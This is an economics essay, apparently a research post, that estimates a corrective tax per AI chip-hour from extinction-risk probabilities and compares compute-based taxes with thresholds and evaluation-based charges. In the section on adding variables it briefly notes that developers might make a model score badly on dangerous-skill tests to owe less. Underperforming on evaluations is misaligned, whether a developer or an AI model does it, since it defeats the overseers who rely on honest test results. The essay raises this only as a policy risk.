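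The chip count is uncertain because most of Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips have a 90 percent interval that spans a factor of two. Nobody knows how many hours the average chip spends idle, either. If the same 30 million chips ran half the time, the average damage per hour of use would be $26.

The calculation divides harm to Americans by chip-hours worldwide because a chip in Norway can endanger Americans as much as a chip in Texas. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. Dividing by American chip-hours alone would give $18 per chip-hour, but it would attribute the danger from all other chips to American ones.

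The even split over ten years is a more serious weakness, because compute won't stay level that long. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If the number of chips doubled every year for a decade and the ten-year risk was still 1 percent, the $34 trillion would be spread over about a hundred times as many chip-hours, and the average damage would be 13 cents per chip-hour. If the number grew 2.5-fold a year for three years and then stopped growing, the average would be $1.09.

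A government could avoid predicting the growth of compute by recalculating the rate each year from that year's risk and chip-hours. But it would then need to know the risk for a single year, and the forecasts for the next few years differ by a factor of about 180.

The $13 figure does not include Jones's adjustment for when the catastrophe happens. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live would have only 30 left if the catastrophe came in ten years, so Jones cuts the value of that life from $10 million to $7.5 million and then discounts it for the delay. These two steps remove about a third of the value, so the average damage would fall from $13 to a little under $9 if all the danger came at the end of the decade.

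### From average to marginal

The tax should equal the marginal damage, which is the average multiplied by the risk elasticity. Suppose that ten times as much compute would raise the ten-year risk from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. On a logarithmic curve, the elasticity at today's level is the half a percentage point divided by the natural logarithm of ten, as a share of the 1 percent risk:

**elasticity = (0.5 / 2.303) / 1 = 0.22**

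**rate = 0.217 × $12.94 = $2.81 per chip-hour**

(A power law through the same two points has an elasticity of 0.18 and gives $2.28.)

A rate of $2.81 per chip-hour means that a million extra chip-hours raise the chance of human extinction this year by a little less than one in a billion, which is too small a change for any experiment to detect. The figure of half a percentage point is also a guess that isn't based on any measurement.

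If ten times the compute adds half a percentage point of risk, the rate is the same whatever the current level of risk. For example, if the risk is 10 percent today and would rise to 10.5 percent, the average damage is $129 per chip-hour and the elasticity is 0.022, so the rate is again $2.81. Two people who disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone could therefore still agree on the tax, if they agreed on how many percentage points of risk the extra compute would add.

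If the tax didn't change anyone's behaviour, it would raise $738 billion a year worldwide. A tax set at the average damage of $13 per chip-hour would raise the full $3.4 trillion, but it would be more than four times the harm each chip-hour adds.

### Comparison with rents and chip prices

A one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A tax of $2.81 an hour would more than double the March price. Customers who rent by the hour without a contract pay more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, puts the range at about $2 to $12 and cites a median of $3.39. Amazon's price for reserved blocks of time works out at $5.97 an hour per H100, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

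The tax is a fixed amount, so customers who pay the least would face the largest percentage increase. It would add 120 percent to the contract price, 83 percent to the median and 47 percent to Amazon's price.

A government that preferred to collect the tax when a chip is sold would have to charge about $123,000 for an H100, assuming five years of constant use. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists the chip itself at $25,000. The difference is greater for some other chips. Google's TPU v6e has about 93 percent of the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and the same table puts its price at about $4,100, so the tax would be 28 times the price. (That is what Google pays its suppliers, and an outside customer would pay more.)

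The tax would also reduce the amount of compute used, which would raise the correct rate, because marginal damage on a logarithmic curve rises as compute falls. Suppose the rent before tax stays at $2.35, and a 1 percent rise in the total price cuts use by half a percent. The rate then settles at about $4.95, with 17 million chips running instead of 30 million.

If use fell by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the rate would never settle. Each increase in the rate would reduce the number of chips running, which would justify another increase. Every chip-hour would do more harm than it was worth to the user, so the calculation would support a ban. It would also rely on the logarithmic curve at low levels of compute, where the curve makes little sense.

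### The charge for a training run

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would use about twice the compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. It would take about 700 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. The average damage for such a run would be about $9 billion and the marginal charge about $2 billion.

Renting those chip-hours at the contract price would cost $1.65 billion. A commenter on *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* warns that rental prices are a poor guide to the cost of the largest runs, because a developer has to build a special system for them and can't rent many small clusters instead. The charge can also be compared with a company's total spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power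 and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a charge of $9 billion for one run would equal about three months of spending, and a charge of $2 billion would equal two or three weeks.

A leading company could afford the tax on one such run, but the same rate would apply to every other chip it used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI may have had slightly more. At $2.81 an hour, DeepMind would owe between $25 billion and $62 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a similar tax could roughly double its compute costs.

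The charge for a run also depends on the numerical precision the developer uses. Epoch AI believes that major laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers in training, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the developer used 8-bit numbers and kept the chips equally busy, the run would take 350 million chip-hours and the developer would owe $1 billion for the same number of operations.

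A similar problem affects inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its computing power, measured by 8-bit speed, grew 2.6-fold. An average chip-hour therefore does about 1.8 times as much of this work as it did a year earlier. If the danger comes mainly from agents, the tax on a chip-hour should have risen by a similar proportion.

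Outsiders couldn't check a company's bill. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that the leading developers don't publish their training compute and that researchers' estimates can be off by a factor of 30. With an error that large in either direction, a bill estimated at $2 billion could be anything from $66 million to $59 billion. The companies know the true figures, and Ritchie notes that they already need them for regulatory reporting, so a tax office with the power to demand them could check the bill much better than the public could.

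### What moves the rate most

The table changes one input at a time. The low probability is roughly the risk over a decade implied by the tournament superforecasters' estimate of extinction, and the high one is the top of the wider range that Jones tried. The values of life come from the totals calculated earlier for different groups of people.

| Change from the illustration | Rate per chip-hour | Charge for a run of 10^27 FLOP |
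|---|---|---|
| None | $2.81 | $2.0 billion |
| Ten-year risk of 0.05% | $0.14 | $99 million |
| Ten-year risk of 10% | $28 | $20 billion |
| Americans at $14.1 million each | $3.96 | $2.8 billion |
| Everyone in the world, adjusted for income | $25 | $18 billion |
| Everyone in the world at $14.1 million | $94 | $66 billion |
| Elasticity of 0.01 | $0.13 | $91 million |
| Elasticity of 0.45 | $5.82 | $4.1 billion |
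| Elasticity of 1 | $13 | $9.1 billion |
| Elasticity of 2 | $26 | $18 billion |
| 20 million chips running | $4.21 | $3.0 billion |
| 50 million chips running | $1.69 | $1.2 billion |

The probability rows hold the elasticity at 0.22, which implies that a larger risk rises by more percentage points for the same increase in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute instead adds a fixed 0.5 percentage points of risk, those rows don't apply, and the rate stays at $2.81 whatever the probability.

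The number of chips affects the rate least, changing it by a factor of 2.5 across the table, although researchers have studied this input most closely. The value of life changes the rate by a factor of 34. Most of that comes from whether foreigners are counted, which is a choice for voters that research can't settle.

Probability and elasticity each change the rate by a factor of about 200. Elasticity is the greater problem because its true range is wider than the table's. In the earlier S-shaped example, it is 2 when AI is at the dangerous threshold and 0.0004 when compute is ten times higher. With a steeper curve, it reaches 20 at the threshold, which would make the rate $259. The elasticity could also be zero or negative. Forecasters have argued about the probability for years, but hardly anyone has tried to estimate the elasticity.

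Counting future generations can outweigh every other input to the rate. With no discounting and a future of a million years, the rate would be about $620,000 per chip-hour. Nobody would run a chip at that price, so the choice of discount rate would settle whether to run it, regardless of the evidence about AI.

Errors in different inputs multiply. With a 0.05 percent risk, an elasticity of 0.01, and counting only American lives, at $10 million each, the rate is about two thirds of a cent. With a 10 percent risk, an elasticity of 2, and counting every life in the world at that same value, the rate is about $8,700, more than a million times as much.

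The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes, so a government might prefer to give each one a range and combine the ranges. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the ten-year risk is between 0.05 and 10 percent, and 90 percent sure that the elasticity is between 0.01 and 1. Suppose also that the two are independent and lognormally distributed, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. With the rest of the illustration unchanged, the median rate is 91 cents, and there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 3 cents and $31.

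The mean is about $8.90, almost ten times the median, because a small chance of a very high rate pulls it up. A tax on expected harm should use the mean, but the government would then charge far more than it thought was probably right, and the amount would depend mostly on the top end of two ranges it had guessed.

### Charges based on the cost of offsetting the harm

People who worry about AI have tried to put a price on their own contribution to the danger, using units other than the chip-hour. In one calculation from 2025, a Claude subscriber estimated how much a customer should give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm of paying for a language model. The reasoning is that each dollar of revenue makes an AI company more valuable, which lets it raise and spend more money on building powerful systems. In symbols:

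**donation per dollar = m × r × (K / S)**

Here m is the increase in the company's value for each extra dollar of revenue. A typical start-up is worth about 7 times its revenue, and Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of 36 times its revenue. The variable r is the share of that value which the company raises from investors and spends, between 5 and 20 percent. S is the yearly spending of all frontier AI companies, which the subscriber put at $66 billion for 2026. K is the cost of offsetting all the harm those companies do. The AI safety community now spends $30 million to $100 million a year, and the subscriber guessed that offsetting the harm would take 10 to 100 times as much, so K is between $300 million and $10 billion.

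If m is 7, r is 10 percent and K is $3 billion, each dollar of subscription leads to 70 cents of extra spending. Each dollar of spending needs about 4.5 cents of offsets, so the donation is about 3 cents per subscription dollar. The full model, which uses a range for each input, gives a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents. At the mean, someone with a $20 monthly subscription should give about $17 a month.

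As in the chip-hour calculation, a few extreme cases account for most of the mean. Setting m to 36, r to 20 percent and K to $10 billion gives only $1.09. If that were the highest possible result and half the results were below 6 cents, the mean could not exceed 58 cents. The model must therefore allow values well beyond the ranges the subscriber gave in words.

The figure for S also looks wrong. The subscriber took $63 billion of fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and assumed that this was half the industry's total and that the money would last 18 months. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year, not $66 billion, which would lower the mean donation to about 68 cents if nothing else changed. Spending has since grown much larger. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 and Anthropic's recent rate of spending alone total about $90 billion a year. A larger S lowers the donation per dollar,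 but the cost of offsetting the harm has probably risen too.

An older calculation sets a charge for each researcher an AI company hires. It starts from a 2017 estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that an extra $10 million could solve 1 percent of the existential risk from AI. At that rate, $1 billion would solve all of it. The calculation divides this among the world's 20,000 AI researchers and gets $45,000 each, although the correct answer is $50,000. It also puts the cost of a safety researcher at about $100,000 a year, so a company could instead hire one for every two people working on capabilities.

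The $5,000 error matters less than two other problems. The $1 billion is a one-time payment that would remove the whole risk, but companies are charged every year, so after ten years they would have paid to remove it about nine times over. The calculation also assumes that the last 1 percent of risk costs no more to remove than the first. If each $10 million removed 1 percent of the remaining risk, $1 billion would remove only 63 percent of the original risk.

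Both calculations estimate the cost of offsetting the harm rather than the harm itself, and neither includes the number of people who might die or the value of their lives. Spread over 263 billion chip-hours, the subscriber's range for K comes to 0.1 to 4 cents per chip-hour, and the older calculation's $1 billion comes to less than half a cent. The average damage in the illustration is at least 340 times as large as any of these figures.

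The illustrative tax of $2.81 an hour on an H100 that rents for $2.35 comes to $1.20 per dollar of rent. This is similar to the 87 cents only by coincidence, so the 87 cents doesn't support the illustrative rate. If the world's population doubled, the harm from a catastrophe would double, but the cost of safety research might not change.

An offset price can still be the right charge if the money can buy a way to prevent the harm. In the dye works example, each tonne of output does $50 of damage to the neighbours' washing. If a $5 filter could remove all the smoke from a tonne, fitting it would be the cheapest solution, and a $5 charge to pay for it would be enough. But if the owner paid $5 and nobody knew how to build the filter, the neighbours would still lose $50. The model rests on the assumption that spending money is enough to make AI safe, which the subscriber admits is false. As long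 as it is false, a company that paid the offset price would leave most of the harm unpaid for.

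## How well compute stands in for danger

The illustrative rate of $2.81 is the same for every chip-hour, although an hour spent training a new frontier model surely carries more risk than an hour spent removing backgrounds from photos. Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a government taxes in place of the harm itself. Economists have studied proxy taxes since the 1970s, mostly on cars, and can calculate how much of the harm such a tax corrects. That amount depends on how much danger varies from one chip-hour to the next and on which users cut back when the price rises. Both factors probably make a flat tax on compute less effective.

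### The best flat tax

Suppose five companies each use chips for a different purpose. Four of the uses are harmless, and the fifth does $50 of expected harm per chip-hour. Each company buys one chip-hour less for every dollar of tax. With no tax, the dangerous company buys 50 chip-hours that do more harm than the company gains from them. The net loss ranges from almost $50 on the least valuable of these, which is worth barely more than its price, to almost nothing on the most valuable, which is worth almost $50 more than its price. The average net loss is therefore $25, and the total is $1,250.

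A tax of $50 per chip-hour on the dangerous company alone would remove the whole loss. If the government can't tell which company is dangerous, it has to charge all five the same, and the best flat tax is the average damage, $10. The dangerous company gives up ten chip-hours, which cuts the loss from its use to $800. But each harmless company also gives up ten chip-hours, worth an average of $5 more than their price, so the four of them lose $200 in total. The combined loss is $1,000, only 20 percent less than it would be without a tax.

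The simple average is right here because all five companies respond equally to price. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that in general the best uniform charge is a weighted average of the damages:

**flat tax = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)**

Here d is the damage from one chip-hour of each use, and b is the number of chip-hours the user gives up for each dollar of tax. If the dangerous company responds a quarter as much as the others, the best flat tax is (0.25 × $50) / 4.25, or about $2.94, and it removes only 6 percent of the loss. A $10 tax would be worse than no tax, because it would still cost the harmless companies $200 but reduce the loss from the dangerous use by only $112.50.

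The term dP/dC in the Pigouvian formula therefore has to describe the chip-hours that the tax eliminates, which may not be typical. The $2.81 rate is based on the assumption that they are. If a fifth of the world's chip-hours carried all the danger, and their users were a quarter as responsive to the tax as everyone else, the best flat rate would be 83 cents.

That pattern is plausible for AI. A company racing to build the most capable model may pay almost any price for compute, while a university might drop its project. Compute may also be a small part of a criminal's costs. An attacker who needs 1,000 chip-hours would owe $2,810, which would do little to deter someone hoping to steal a million dollars.

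Diamond also found that the rule changes when each person's demand depends on how much others use, as it does on a congested road. AI companies buy compute partly to keep up with their rivals, so a tax that slowed the leading company might cause the others to buy less too. The weights would have to include that reaction.

### Evidence from cars

Drivers of the dirtiest cars responded most to fuel prices. Knittel and Sandler (2013), in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, applied Diamond's formula to fuel taxes, using California smog-check records from 1998 to 2008. A fuel tax charges the same for every gallon, although an old car may emit far more pollution per gallon than a new one. A 10 percent rise in the fuel price cut driving by 2.9 percent among the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides, but made almost no difference among the cleanest quarter. The best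 fuel tax was therefore about 50 percent higher than the average damage.

Even that tax removed only about 30 percent of the loss from pollution, and only 25 percent in the second half of the period. In the version they published in 2018, Knittel and Sandler put the share at less than a third. A fuel tax can't do better because cars with the same fuel consumption differ so much in their emissions.

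Knittel and Sandler also derived a shortcut for damages that follow a lognormal distribution:

**share of the loss that the best flat tax removes = e^(−σ²)**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the damage per unit. If 90 percent of chip-hours are within a factor of three of the median danger, the best flat tax removes 64 percent of the loss. It removes 14 percent if the factor is ten, and less than 0.1 percent if the factor is 100. A factor of 100 is plausible. In the earlier example of risk at the frontier, the right tax was about $1,430 per chip-hour for the company that set a new record, $143 for a follower that matched it, and nothing for everyone else.

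A government can do better if it varies the tax with something it can observe. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, worked out how much better. Call the gap between the tax on a unit and the harm it does the error. If demand is linear and every use responds equally to price, then

**loss = ½ × b × (sum of the squared errors)**

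Because the loss grows with the square of the error, a tax that is $20 wrong does four times as much damage as one that is $10 wrong, and a few badly mispriced uses can account for most of the loss. The best tax equals the harm predicted by a least-squares regression of harm on the observed variable. The regression's R², the share of the variation in harm that the variable explains, is the share of the possible gain that the tax achieves.

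That gain is measured against a flat tax at the average damage, not against no tax. For example, American fuel-economy rules act like a tax on a car's official fuel consumption per mile. But a car's total emissions also depend on how far people drive it before scrapping it, and some models last much longer than others. When Jacobsen and colleagues compared lifetime emissions with official fuel consumption across models, they got an R² of 0.29. The rules thus achieve about 29 percent of what a government could gain by replacing a uniform tax with one based on each model's lifetime emissions.

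In the five-company example, a flat tax removes 20 percent of the loss. An extra variable with an R² of 0.29 would remove 29 percent of the remaining 80 percent, for a total of 43 percent.

Some proxies do very well. Jacobsen and colleagues found that using older, less accurate laboratory tests of fuel economy still achieved more than 95 percent of the possible gain. They could check this because odometer readings gave them cars' lifetime mileage, which they needed to measure the true harm. There is no record of the catastrophic risk from different uses of chips, so an economist can't yet run the regression for compute and must instead examine each reason danger per chip-hour varies and how large the variation might be.

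### Better methods and smaller models

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given dangerous capability, so the tax on that capability shrinks every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at two- to sixfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of about 3.5-fold falls in that range, but some recent estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, finds 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

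The table starts from the charge of about $2 billion for a run of 10^27 FLOP. It shows what a developer would owe for reaching the same capability in later years if the rate didn't change.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $670 million | $220 million | $74 million |
| 10-fold | $200 million | $20 million | $2 million |
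| 60-fold | $33 million | $560,000 | $9,300 |

The government could raise the rate to keep up. If the rate rose tenfold a year, it would go from $2.81 per chip-hour to $28 after one year and $281 after two, and everyone with a harmless use would pay that too. A single rising rate also can't account for the difference between developers with good methods and those with poor ones. A tax would fail if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that regulation based on compute would probably become unworkable at that point.

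If most of the danger comes from models more capable than any before them, as Lester suggested, a developer who reaches last year's capability with less compute adds little risk. Lower compute requirements increase the risk of misuse much more, because many more people can then afford to train a model that helps make a pathogen.

Some evidence indicates that compute is a better proxy than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and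 data, both of which help more as compute grows.

Much of the seemingly steady progress in methods may therefore come from using more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the measured gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. If so, developers with few chips would benefit less from better methods than the leaders do, and compute would still be a fairly good indicator of danger. However, the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments left out improvements in data. Epoch AI thinks better data explains more of the past year's progress, since training compute didn't grow much.

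Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model partly on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is a clearer problem for the proxy. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Its developer would therefore have owed about 3 percent of the tax due on the teacher.

Chinese developers have a strong reason to use distillation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. A White House memorandum of April 2026 argued that models distilled without permission seem to match the originals only on selected tests. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was true until a few months earlier but no longer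 always holds, citing the hacking skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

Some of the danger from a student model comes from the compute that trained its teacher, because the student would have been weaker without that compute. A Pigouvian tax would charge the teacher's developer for that share of the danger. This is a reason to tax frontier training runs more than the risk from frontier models alone would justify.

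### Compute outside the main training run

Developers improve a model after its main training run by fine-tuning it on examples, rewarding good answers and teaching it to use tools. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that this post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as the main run. If a developer uses 1 percent more compute and gets the effect of five times as much, the tax per unit of effective compute falls by about 80 percent.

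Developers have since put much more compute into post-training, and the size of the final training run now predicts capability poorly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Yet Ho and colleagues place GPT-5 at 2.65 on their capability scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a difference about equal to one year of progress at the frontier.

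A tax on final training runs would have charged OpenAI less for GPT-5 than for a less capable model. A tax on every chip-hour would probably have charged it more for GPT-5, because Epoch AI thinks that model took more compute in total, including experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers.

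Inference causes a similar problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model trained below a legal threshold as powerful as one trained above it. This effect has limits, since a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of the compute if someone gave it 100,000 times the usual amount. A threshold that counted inference would have to depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it. A tax per chip-hour avoids this difficulty because it charges for inference as it happens.

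Some of the standard objections to compute as a measure of danger apply only to counting the training run, so a tax on all chip-hours avoids them. But it would charge the same for an hour of inference that plans a cyberattack as for an hour that helps with homework. The tax on a given attack would also shrink over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests falls five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold.

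### Purpose, safeguards and access

Specialised biological models may be the largest exception to the rule that more compute means more danger. They learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and they need far less compute than a leading language model. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for them, a thousandth of the general one. At the illustrative rate, the tax on a run of that size would be about $200,000, compared with $2 billion for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If the biological model were even a hundredth as dangerous as the large one, its tax would be a hundred times too low.

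A model that exceeds a compute threshold may not be dangerous at all. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, noted that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the lower threshold for biological models by a factor of six without seeming to present a different kind of risk from earlier models. Hooker also pointed out that this threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could easily avoid it by keeping that share below half. Developers could avoid a special tax rate for biological models in the same way.

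Safeguards can reduce a model's danger without reducing the compute it uses. Hooker compares two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. The tax would be the same on both, or slightly higher on the safer model if its safety training took extra compute. In the dye works example, a tax on each tonne of output gives the owner no reason to fit a filter. Likewise, a tax on compute rewards a company for using fewer chips but not for making each chip-hour safer, which may be the cheaper way to reduce the risk.

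Access to the model matters at least as much. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who make them. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. The tax on the training run is the same either way. People can also run some open models on personal computers, where collecting a tax per chip-hour would be hopeless.

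Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model is therefore likely to be freely available within a year. This weakens the case for charging a closed model much less than an open one, unless the extra months give defenders time to prepare.

Some uses of compute reduce the risk, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour or looking for software flaws in order to fix them. The damage from these uses is negative, and a flat tax discourages them. Suppose one of the four harmless companies in the example prevents $30 of harm with each chip-hour. The average damage falls from $10 to $4, and a flat tax of $4 removes only 2.4 percent of the loss. The government would do much better to subsidise that company and tax the dangerous one, if it could identify them.

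### The dispute over compute thresholds

Regulators already use compute as a proxy for danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the model's developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A 2023 US executive order required reports for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Hooker argues that compute thresholds like these are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", partly because larger models aren't reliably better. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the best score on a public leaderboard rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

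Researchers can't predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws, which often rest on fewer than 100 models, work well for some skills, such as writing code, and badly for others. Hooker therefore sees no scientific reason to set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 rather than at some other number, and no government has given such a reason.

FLOP is also hard to count. Some models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each question. The rules don't make clear whether a developer should count the training of every expert. They are similarly unclear about systems that combine several separately trained models, and about models that one company starts and another finishes. Once money depends on the count, companies will choose whichever reading costs them least. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure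 once it becomes a target.

A tax would strengthen that effect. A developer who halves the compute for a 10^27 FLOP run saves about $800 million at the contract price, and about $1.8 billion with the tax. Some of the extra research would go into efficiency and distillation, which weaken the link between compute and danger. Jacobsen and colleagues assume that the harm from each product stays fixed when the tax changes, which might not be true here.

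Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is correlated with a model's errors in predicting text, those errors with its capabilities, and its capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If, for illustration, each were a fairly strong 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or 0.51, and the R² would be 0.26. Compute would then be about as good a proxy as the one used in the fuel-economy rules.

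In defence of compute, they argue that regulators need something they can measure easily and early. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. With a given method, a developer can't cut compute without losing capability. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million when they wrote, and one of 10^25 about $7 million. They expect better algorithms to gradually make compute a weaker proxy, but they regard such improvements as ordinary progress rather than evasion.

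Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as an "initial filter" to choose which models to examine, then use tests of the model itself to set requirements for its developer. They think Hooker's paper lacks nuance about compute's role as a filter and about how existing laws use compute.

Later work supports both sides. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) endorses the filter but projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26, so a fixed threshold would catch more models every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) builds on Hooker's argument, adding that fine-tuning and distillation can produce capable models that stay under the limit. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently used the most training compute. GPT-5 is an exception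 if one counts only the final training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

A tax avoids some of the problems with thresholds because it has no cutoff for companies to stay below. If more companies train large models, the government has to send more bills but doesn't have to inspect more models. But a tax is harder to defend in a more important way. Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should trigger cheap, provisional requirements, while costly and final ones need better measures. A $2 billion tax bill is costly and, unless the government can refund it, final. By their reasoning, compute can help decide which companies to examine but shouldn't alone determine the tax.

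### Adding variables to the tax

Economists faced a similar problem with cars, because inspectors couldn't measure each car's emissions reliably enough to tax them. In *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, Fullerton and West (2010) looked for the best combination of taxes on fuel, engine size and vehicle age. An extra variable is useful only if it captures harm that the existing ones miss. In Jacobsen and colleagues' analysis, setting separate fuel-economy standards for cars and trucks raised R² by no more than 0.013, because the distinction does little to predict how long a vehicle lasts. Knittel and Sandler found that varying the fuel tax by county removed less than 5 additional percentage points of the loss, while varying it by type of vehicle, especially by age, helped most.

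For compute, the size of the training run is the easiest variable to add because developers already know it. If two of the five companies train very large models and the dangerous company is one of them, the government can charge those two $25 per chip-hour and the others nothing.

| Tax in the five-company example | Loss left | Share of the original loss removed | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,250 | 0% | – |
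| $10 on all five | $1,000 | 20% | 0 |
| $25 on the two with large runs | $625 | 50% | 0.375 |
| $50 on the dangerous company | $0 | 100% | 1 |

The table also shows how much better information is worth. Learning which two companies have large runs is worth up to $375, and a test that then picks out the dangerous one is worth up to another $625. If the test costs more than $625, the government should keep the cruder tax.

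The definition of a large run would have to change as methods improve. Hooker recommends thresholds that adjust automatically, for example by covering the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models. A tax could set the threshold for its higher rate in the same way. The definition should also include experiments and the compute used to generate training data, or developers would move work out of the final run to avoid the higher rate. Heim and Koessler advise counting only the main run because remeasuring a model after every round of fine-tuning is impractical. That objection matters less for a tax that already charges every chip-hour.

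Evaluation results would be a closer proxy for danger than compute is. Ho and colleagues' capability scale takes little effort to produce, since it uses existing test scores and a computer can fit it in seconds. It explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for single tests. But general capability isn't the same as danger, and models with similar overall scores differ in particular skills. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. A government worried about hacking would care more about the second comparison.

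Tests of dangerous skills are a better basis for a tax, and Hooker suggests including them in an index of risk. They also cost more, because they require specialists to design the tasks and a measure of how well human experts do on them. If a full set of tests cost $20 million, it would add 1 percent to the $2 billion tax on a run of 10^27 FLOP, but it would cost a hundred times the tax on a biological model charged $200,000. It therefore makes sense to test the largest runs, and to test small models only when there is some other sign that they are dangerous, as Heim and Koessler's filter does.

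Timing and honesty are harder problems than cost. Test results arrive after the developer has used the compute, so the government would have to collect a provisional tax during training and settle the difference later. A company that owes more when its model scores well on a hacking test also has a reason to make the model score badly. Heim and Koessler warn that developers might be able to change a model's test score without much changing what it can do, whereas they can't easily change the compute used without affecting the model's abilities. The government would need its own testers, with enough access to the model to find skills the developer had hidden.

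At least some access terms would be easy to include. Whether a company has published a model's weights is public knowledge, so the government could add a charge at publication. It is much harder to judge how well a company screens its users or how securely it stores the weights. A stolen model is as free of safeguards as one whose developer has published the weights, and the company may not discover the theft for months.

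## Benefits of compute and the sign of the net rate

The illustrative rate of $2.81 per chip-hour counts only harm. Compute also benefits people outside the transaction, and a corrective tax should subtract what they gain:

**net rate = V × dP/dC − B**

B is the external benefit of one more unit of compute. If B is larger than the expected harm, the net rate is negative and the government should pay a subsidy.

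### Which benefits count

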